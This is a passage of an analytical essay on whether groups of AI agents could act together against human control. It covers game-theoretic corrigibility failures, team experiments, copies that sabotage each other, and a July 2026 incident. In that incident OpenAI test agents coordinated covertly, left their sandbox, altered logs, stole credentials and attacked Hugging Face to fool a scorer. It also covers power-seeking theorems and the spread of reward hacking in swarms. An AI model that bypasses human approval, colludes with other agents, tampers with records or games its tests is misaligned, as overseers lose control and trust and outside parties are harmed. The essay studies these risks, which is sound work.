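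The citizens disagreed in all three cases, so a group can count as one agent even if its members want different things, as long as it has a reliable way of turning their choices into a decision. In a multi-model system, the message boards, managers and approval rules also affect what the group pursues, so checking each model's aims is not enough. However, the simulated citizens were simple equations, and the paper discusses agents built on language models only as a possible application.

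### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

People could still stop a group of agents if every agent allowed it. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that are individually corrigible can stop being corrigible as a group.

They build on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how valuable its action would be. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the person approves good actions and blocks bad ones. But real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and β measures how error-prone the person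 is. The agent then waits only if:

|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β

An agent that is confident in its own judgement, or that has an unreliable overseer, will stop asking.

In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. With σ and β both set to 1, an agent working alone waits if it expects its campaign to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the result is a weighted average of the two values. The expected payoffs, each by that agent's own estimate, are:

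| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait (0.49 against 0.48), and agent 2 likewise prefers to wait if agent 1 scraps its own. But if both wait, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. Neither agent is trying to escape control, and both want the firm to do well. Each launches because the manager might approve only the other campaign.

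Agrawal and colleagues found that the example is not a fluke, even though its margins are tiny and both agents start close to the limit of 0.5. Corrigibility carries over when the value of acting together is exactly the sum of the separate values, but it can fail under many other rules. For example, if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will no longer wait when it expects the other to act, because the total of 0.55 exceeds the limit. However, the result covers only two idealised agents that share one overseer and cannot communicate. Real agents could talk, which might help them agree to wait or agree not to.

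Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested real models. In ten tasks, a team of agents acted as a consultancy, emailing each other to prepare a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, the team had to propose how a regional bank could raise its profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating against borrowers. In two more tasks, teams wrote software to recommend news articles and to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A single agent also did every task alone.

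With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader compared the consultancy proposals with the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and rated the teams 2.92 points lower than the single agents on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, which earned them high marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also rated the teams lower, giving them 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents.

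The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed their part without considering the ethics of the whole. Agents with broader jobs objected by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had designed a balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Critics on the same team were therefore a weak check. The experiment shows that adding a reviewer is not enough, but it does not refute Drexler's plan, in which the critics would have opposing aims and report to people.

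The effect also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained just as large for news recommendations. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. The agents in these tests were doing their assigned jobs, not conspiring, but the results do mean that a safety test of a single copy may not predict what a team of copies will do.

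### Copies that fight each other

Bostrom expected a clan of copies to avoid most infighting because its members would share a goal. Anthropic tested what happens when copies' instructions conflict. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each trial lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 trials per model.

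Copies of every model tested sabotaged each other when their instructions differed. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised malicious code as another copy's work. A different instruction was enough to turn them against each other, so copies do not automatically take each other's side. This is evidence against step 2, because copies that work for different customers would also have different instructions.

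The later stages of the trials give less reason to hope that AI systems will stay divided. Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had locked out the rest. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in, as a user would want. In several Mythos 5 trials, however, they held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The copy working in Rust looked for a contest that would seem neutral but favour its own version. These copies negotiated a settlement against their users' interests without having been trained for that particular dispute.

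### Whether conflict would protect people

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect friction. Developers train and test AI on fixed texts, tests and measures of success, which do not react to what the AI does. Once they release a system, people, companies and other AI systems adapt to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding. This adaptation speeds up as the system exploits those patterns harder.

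The paper defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Price-fixing algorithms are uncooperative in this sense, and Trivedi and colleagues list them among their examples of failure. AI systems could therefore fail to cooperate with society and still collude with each other, so the paper doesn't answer the takeover argument, though its title sounds like it does.

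Their examples also show how rivalry can hurt bystanders. In one, three competing AI reservation services make false bookings to secure restaurant tables for their users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people end up without dinner while tables stand empty. Something similar happened when Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity. The agents flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

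The same logic applies to weapons, where the harm could be greater. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act without it, each country gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait, but by acting if it expects the other to act. Two systems that would each accept human control if they were alone could bypass it because each expects the other to do so.

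Conflict between AI systems could still protect people from a takeover. Systems that sabotage each other are easier to notice than ones that quietly cooperate, and a system that is losing might seek human help. People could then side with the systems that accept oversight against those that don't. This works only if people can tell which promises are sincere and still have something the AI systems need. If the AI systems can check each other's promises better than people can, they are more likely to make a deal among themselves. Rivals also have a reason to settle when fighting would destroy a lot. Mythos 5's truces suggest that newer models may be getting better at settling, so people would be wise to use any division between AI systems early.

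## The July 2026 case of cooperating agents at OpenAI

Most of the evidence on whether AI agents would act together comes from simulations, but there is a real case from July 2026. Hundreds of agents found each other while OpenAI was testing them separately, then pooled their work and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to cooperate or to attack anyone.

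### How the agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Some tasks are probably impossible, because the flaw gives no access to the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

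The trouble had started in training two months earlier, on May 12, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on a shared internal system asking other agents for it. Other agents began leaving notes too, and the system became an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board in late May, but the leaders responsible for security incidents did not realise what was happening. On June 27 an alert led staff to a test whose agents were using the board. OpenAI later disclosed that the staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the system. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board.

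Testing resumed on July 7, with tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for help on the rebuilt system. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they could have passed the test immediately. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. The agents spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. In the process, they left their isolated environment, reached the internet and tried to alter the records of their actions.

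On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed publicly and shared them with the group. The break-in began early the next morning. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the main coordinators were all gone by early that day. The investigators never learned why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

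OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only on July 20, a week later. On July 17, it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In the meantime, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### What the investigators could see

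Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for the investigation. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

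The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. It did not cover the message boards in May, the later break-in at OpenAI or the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

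Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, while an unreleased research model had powered the rest. The readers sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reader did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators did not catch the AI readers lying, but they could not rule it out.

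The basic counts are still fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one. Claims about why the agents acted are less certain, because they depend more on the AI readers' judgement.

OpenAI and METR also differ on the altered records. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found altered passages in about 7% of the transcripts it received. These alterations were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful one would have been harder to notice.

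### How many joined and how many refused

About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Some accounts, including *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), give 533 attackers instead of 700. In METR's findings, 533 is the number of agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined it. The 700 attackers also include agents that had reached the board more recently.

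The number of agents that refused is harder to establish. Leech and Fraser write that around 50 declined, which matches the remaining tenth of the 533. But some of these could have stayed out because they were busy with something else or because their runs had ended. METR describes one agent that called the attack malicious and took no part. Another recognised "huge ethical risks" and avoided deleting or restarting anything at Hugging Face, but kept using its stolen access. OpenAI quotes other agents that declined, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". Probably between a handful and 50 agents deliberately refused. Some of the roughly 500 board users that never attacked had finished before the attack started, so they cannot all be counted as refusing.

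Some agents dissented, but the investigators found none that warned a person. In the transcripts, they found between three and six that considered it. Some of these thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. A few raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board. According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

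This weakens the hope that one honest system in a large group will expose the others. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would do so would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or the agents' decisions were closely linked, and both are plausible for copies of one model.

However, the conditions were nearly the opposite of those Drexler recommends. The agents were mostly identical, could all talk to each other, and had no obvious way to report a problem and no reward for doing so. A reporting button might have changed the result, and this would be easy to test.

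### Leaders, specialists and volunteers

About ten hours after the board started, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder gave it a file of notes and let it take over. The new agent decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this agent.

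Other agents became the "owners" of particular projects and could veto a plan or ask the group to hold off. During the attack on Hugging Face, new coordinators took over and agents specialised. Some looked for weaknesses, others searched for login details, and others handled communication. To guard against impostors, agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them.

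METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But by July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, its main goal, and it often coordinated badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another ignored requests to pause and blocked the other agents' work.

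The agents were surprisingly deferential to one another. OpenAI describes one that planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm outside infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the second had no more authority than the first.

Deference could also restrain the group. One agent asked the board for consent to email a real person and request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. It is odd that the agents were willing to break into a company but not to send a misleading email.

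Some agents gave up their own task for the group. The leading agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated. After others urged it on, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

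The volunteers often sacrificed little, although their behavior looks altruistic. Many believed they had already failed, because the scorer they imagined would see that they had obtained the flag improperly. An agent that still expected to pass cancelled its experiment when it estimated the risk to its own task at more than 10%.

Self-interest still doesn't fully explain why the agents cooperated. OpenAI scored each agent separately, so an agent that cared only about its own score would have used the others' discoveries and contributed nothing. METR did not notice any agents doing this. Many shared what they found with no clear benefit to themselves, and some wrote in their private reasoning that they wanted to help their "peers". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's training for teamwork carried over to agents that were never supposed to interact.

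### Why they attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

The investigators had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common:

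| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents attacked mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% mainly to get solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but their account fits the order of events better, since an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it. The two accounts also partly agree, because most agents had both reasons, and OpenAI itself notes that many kept attacking because of the scorer days after they had found the correct flag.

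Leech and Fraser read the third row as evidence that two-thirds of the new attackers were seeking power. That reading goes too far if they mean the agents wanted power for its own sake, because almost all of these agents also wanted to beat the scorer, and more access could help with that. The row does show that agents can start collecting access without a definite plan for using it, even when their final aim is as small as passing a test.

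### How much the test conditions explain

OpenAI described the case as an "outlier scenario" that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. There is good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. The company later found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit.

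OpenAI ran the tests without many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

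These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction would also matter less if the company ran a hundred times as many agents. Leech and Fraser accept that the case fits the idea of context-dependent misalignment, but they don't think a bad test excuses the behaviour. If impossible tasks reliably trigger it, anyone who writes a hard test risks triggering it too, because it is often unclear in advance whether a hard task can be done. Much ordinary work carries the same risk, since an agent may be asked to fix a program that nobody can fix or find a document that no longer exists.

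The high rate of participation also has a simpler explanation. Cooperative AI points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands in the test, so the fact that 90% of them joined the attack is weak evidence of how a typical copy would behave.

A smaller case in Britain suggests that the problem is not confined to OpenAI's models. In late July, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing them. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reported 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributed most of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and a couple to GPT-5.6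 Sol. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

Copies of Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. Cooperative AI judged this less serious than the OpenAI case, and it was much smaller. But models from two companies have now cooperated across runs without permission. Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in ways similar to OpenAI's, so the two cases may share a cause.

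### How far it was from a takeover

Cotra gave the most alarming assessment, in a post expressing her personal view. Six months earlier, the publicly known cases of cheating involved single agents that edited tests or opened answer files they weren't supposed to see. Cotra wrote that, compared with those cases, the incident felt "more than 50%" of the way to a full AI takeover in terms of the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their projects were, and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She also thought that within six months agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could eventually grow from it.

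Nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is, so the percentage is best read as showing how much the case surprised Cotra, an informed observer. She had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, but the case involved hundreds of agents working together. That difference is a good reason to take her alarm seriously. She also noted that the agents made little effort to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI still took a week to discover what they had done.

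But the group's aim stayed small. Its projects outlasted individual agents, because those whose budgets were running out handed their work to others, although the work was always for the same test. The investigation did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. No one saw what they would have done after passing the test, so the case cannot show that they had any aim that would have lasted beyond it.

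The case is also weak evidence about cooperation between rivals. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and all the agents came from one company, had similar tasks and faced the same imaginary obstacle.

The agents were nowhere near defeating humanity. They depended entirely on OpenAI's computers, and the attack lost most of its strength when many of their runs ended at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest about two days after the break-in began. The agents had succeeded mostly against people who did not know they were there. They had not secured computers of their own or shown that they could keep going against people trying to stop them.

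## Why such a system might want power over people

A takeover, unlike passing a test, would require an aim that lasts beyond a single task and that people stand in the way of. The classic argument for expecting such aims rests on the idea that power helps with almost anything an agent might want, and it does not depend on how any particular AI system works. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines this argument in detail.

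### From almost any aim to power

Bostrom argued in 2012 that we can infer little about an agent's final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, from how intelligent it is. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A chess program needs the same skill to lose as quickly as possible as to win, and in principle a very capable AI could care about nothing except making paperclips. The thesis counters the objection that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself that it should treat people well, but it doesn't imply that bad aims are likely. Anyone who thinks that understanding moral truths is enough to make an agent act on them will reject the thesis.

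Developers try to give AI good aims, but they can't write an aim directly into a model. They reward behaviour instead, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an AI that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Its developers rewarded it for collecting the coin, but it learned to run to the right. The two aims produce the same behaviour unless someone moves the coin. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how training for success at tasks could go wrong in a similar way. An AI might come to "want" to finish the task in front of it, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general, which is already close to wanting power.

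An AI could also seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that the same means are useful for very different final goals. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to cure cancer both have to keep running, and both can use more money, computers and information. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because an AI that no longer wants paperclips will make fewer of them. People can switch an AI off, retrain it or take away its computers, so control over people would be useful to it.

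Even a goal as small as passing a test made other people's login details useful to the July agents. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes their break-in as reconnaissance.

### What the mathematics proves

In 2024 two philosophers questioned whether anyone had shown that power is a convergent goal. J. Dmitri Gallow accepted that some goals are convergent but doubted that power is one of them. David Thorstad examined the existing theorems and argued that they offer little support for worries about catastrophe. Tarsney (2025) replied with more general proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

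In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a series of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent always chooses the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the values it places on the outcomes.

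Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's aims by drawing its values at random. The draw doesn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any pattern of values, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

Now suppose one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. Some agents won't care, because the lottery they like best is available in both. But if the first position lets an agent improve on its best lottery in the second, whatever the agent values, a random agent will choose the first with probability 1.

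Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, the only option a destroyed agent has. Money and computing power fit the model less exactly. They help with most aims, but Tarsney concedes that saying they help with all aims requires considerable idealisation.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it useful by definition, which would make results like these uninteresting. Tarsney answers that the results also imply that an agent may accept some risk to reach a more powerful position. Suppose an agent rates its future at 0.6 if it obeys, 0.9 if it gains power, and 0 if it tries to gain power and fails. It should try if its chance of success is above 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%. If obeying were worth 0.85, the chance would have to be above about 94%. So an AI that can get most of what it wants by cooperating has much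 less reason to rebel.

The proofs are weaker when neither position's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney compares such positions by relabelling the outcomes and checking whether one set would then fit inside the other. A random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set if the smaller one fits strictly inside it, but may be equally likely to choose either if the sets share an edge.

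Many positions can't be ranked at all. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the others each have a chance of 1/3. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, and the others each have a chance of 1/6. Which position gives more power depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B |
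|---|---|---|
| Values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent mainly needs to avoid a disaster, while the second needs to bring about the one thing it likes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. We may therefore learn little from convergence in a world with many strong parties, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

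This changes when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent in the model would want that, unless its prospects were already excellent or it would have to give up too much in the attempt. This connects steps 3 and 4 of the takeover argument, since a system that could defeat humanity would have a much stronger reason to try than one that couldn't. For a group, the reason also depends on how compatible the copies' aims are, because a copy that wins alongside millions of others with different aims might have to share the result.

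Wanting power is also not quite the same as wanting power over people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power in his sense without having taken it from the others. Conflict arises when the parties want different things and won't give way. Tarsney does not defend the orthogonality thesis or claim that real AI systems will have random aims, and he is unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves. Developers don't choose aims at random, so the risk depends a great deal on how well they choose them.

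### Whether real systems pursue aims so consistently

Tarsney's agents judge everything by one fixed standard. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that real AI systems will do this, and thinks people use "goal-directed" in two senses without noticing. Companies have reasons to build AI that is goal-directed in the weaker sense of pushing towards some result in ordinary circumstances, but the takeover argument depends on AI that takes any effective opportunity to get the result, however strange. Grace imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would do this reliably, but it would never try to buy the house next door or improve its own mind. Similarly, an AI that ran Walmart might plan and forecast like a good manager without wanting to control the world for Walmart's sake.

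Some researchers expect AI systems to become more consistent over time, because inconsistent preferences can leave a system worse off. Grace replies that a system which corrects its preferences piece by piece may never become consistent. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

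Since Grace wrote in August 2022, agents have become much better at finding strange routes to a result. An agent that recruits others and breaks into another company when it meets an impossible task is nothing like a set of tidying rules. Her other point has held up better, because an agent can pursue an aim very ingeniously during one task and show no sign of it in the next. The theorems don't apply to an agent whose values change with its surroundings.

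Grace also argues that an AI's values don't have to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us wouldn't regard a future shaped by someone else's values as a catastrophe. Nobody knows how close is close enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, had argued that human value is fragile, and that if an AI had all our values except our dislike of boredom, the best future by its standards might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answers that leaving out a whole value is a different kind of mistake from getting one slightly wrong, and that image generators, which learn faces from examples, almost never leave out the nose.

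The comparison with faces is good but limited, because a face generator only has to produce more faces like the ones it learned from, whereas a very powerful AI would have options that no training example covered. Grace herself acknowledges another exception, which is that if an AI understood its situation and only pretended to share our values, its real values could be almost anything. Developers also can't yet reliably measure how far an AI's values are from ours. After its models took unauthorised actions in security tests, Anthropic said that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

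The problem may be easier with today's agents because users give them their goals in ordinary words. According to Tarsney, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that such language agents are easier to align than agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. However, current agents are a mixture of the two, so a user's instructions only partly determine what they try to do. The July agents had their instructions in plain language, but OpenAI's training had also rewarded persistence and reinforced the use of improvised channels.

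### Amodei's criticism and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) accepts that AI could become dangerous but rejects the idea that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. As he describes it, the usual argument is that gaining power helps with many training tasks, so the model learns to seek power everywhere. He thinks this argument about incentives is too vague to be treated as proof. He also objects to the hidden assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. Other researchers at Anthropic compare the model to an actor or author, with the assistant that users talk to as one of its characters.

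An AI that takes on a character could be dangerous even if it never calculates that power would be useful. Amodei suggests that it might copy the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves extinction for how it treats animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk but not one that is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles."

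In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a straw man. He argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, whether an agent has one goal or many. Even an AI that tried to be virtuous could conclude that it would do more good with more power. He thinks the psychological complexity of today's models reflects their limits, and he expects it to fade as AI improves. A reader's comment under the post quotes Yudkowsky's reply that writers discuss an AI that wants only paperclips because the mechanics are easier to explain. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous.

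The number of goals doesn't matter much, but Yudkowsky's reply is about an AI that judges every action by its results, and Amodei's main doubt is whether training produces AI like that. An honest person may turn down a chance to seize power even when it would advance everything they care about. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it. Developers know more than that, because they can train an AI to dislike power. The disagreement is about whether such a character would survive as AI becomes more capable, which no experiment on current models can settle. Amodei's version of the argument is better supported for now, and it still leaves a serious risk, since even a rare character flaw matters in a system with millions of copies.

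### Why a group might want more than its members

William Anderson argues in Cooperative AI's analysis of the July case that groups of AI agents will tend to have larger aims than the agents that form them. His core argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen about the risk of indirect takeover from agent swarms. He describes three mechanisms, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Formation is about which agents look for help. An agent with a large aim needs more computing power and access than it has, so it has a stronger reason to recruit others. The July agents mostly looked for each other after they got stuck, as Anderson's account would predict, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and the aim was tiny. Anderson expects this to change as AI improves, because the agents that still get stuck will be the ones attempting the most. That seems right for tasks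 that are merely hard, but even a very capable agent can't find a file that doesn't exist, so many future groups could form around small, impossible tasks. Groups may also form more often. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that another message board used by OpenAI agents has been discovered, and expects agents to become more likely to create such channels as they become more capable.

Once a group exists, its aims may drift. If members occasionally pick up new aims, the more ambitious ones should spread, because they give their holders more reason to influence others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) provides strong evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six advanced models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was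 empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did.

Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat gave surprisingly little protection, since 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheat still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

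Vaid's experiments show that exposure spreads cheating, but not that larger aims spread better than small ones. An agent can adopt a cheat and benefit from it immediately, whereas persuading it to join a plan to gain control of a company would be much harder. Suppose each agent with a grand aim approaches ten others and persuades 5% of them, while each agent with a modest aim approaches two and persuades 80%. On average, each holder of the grand aim persuades half a new agent, so that aim dies out, while each holder of the modest aim persuades 1.6, so that aim keeps spreading. The July group's aim did not grow, and Anderson acknowledges it is unclear whether ambitious aims are more contagious once we allow for how hard their holders try to spread them. He also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of misaligned ideas is currently easy to prevent.

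A sense of belonging could make agents easier to persuade. The July agents began calling themselves a "swarm", and one justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* hypothesizes that this identity leads agents to imitate each other, accept tasks that don't help them and put the group first. If so, any aim would spread more easily among them.

If companies keep shutting groups down, selection should leave the ones that hide best and persist longest. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast counts three secret groups at OpenAI over three months, each formed from what was left of the one before. This fits Anderson's account less well than it first appears, because OpenAI erased the first message board by accident, without regard to what its users wanted or how well they hid. Similar agents with similar tasks may simply have built another. Persistence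 also doesn't imply ambition, since an agent can be extremely persistent about passing a test.

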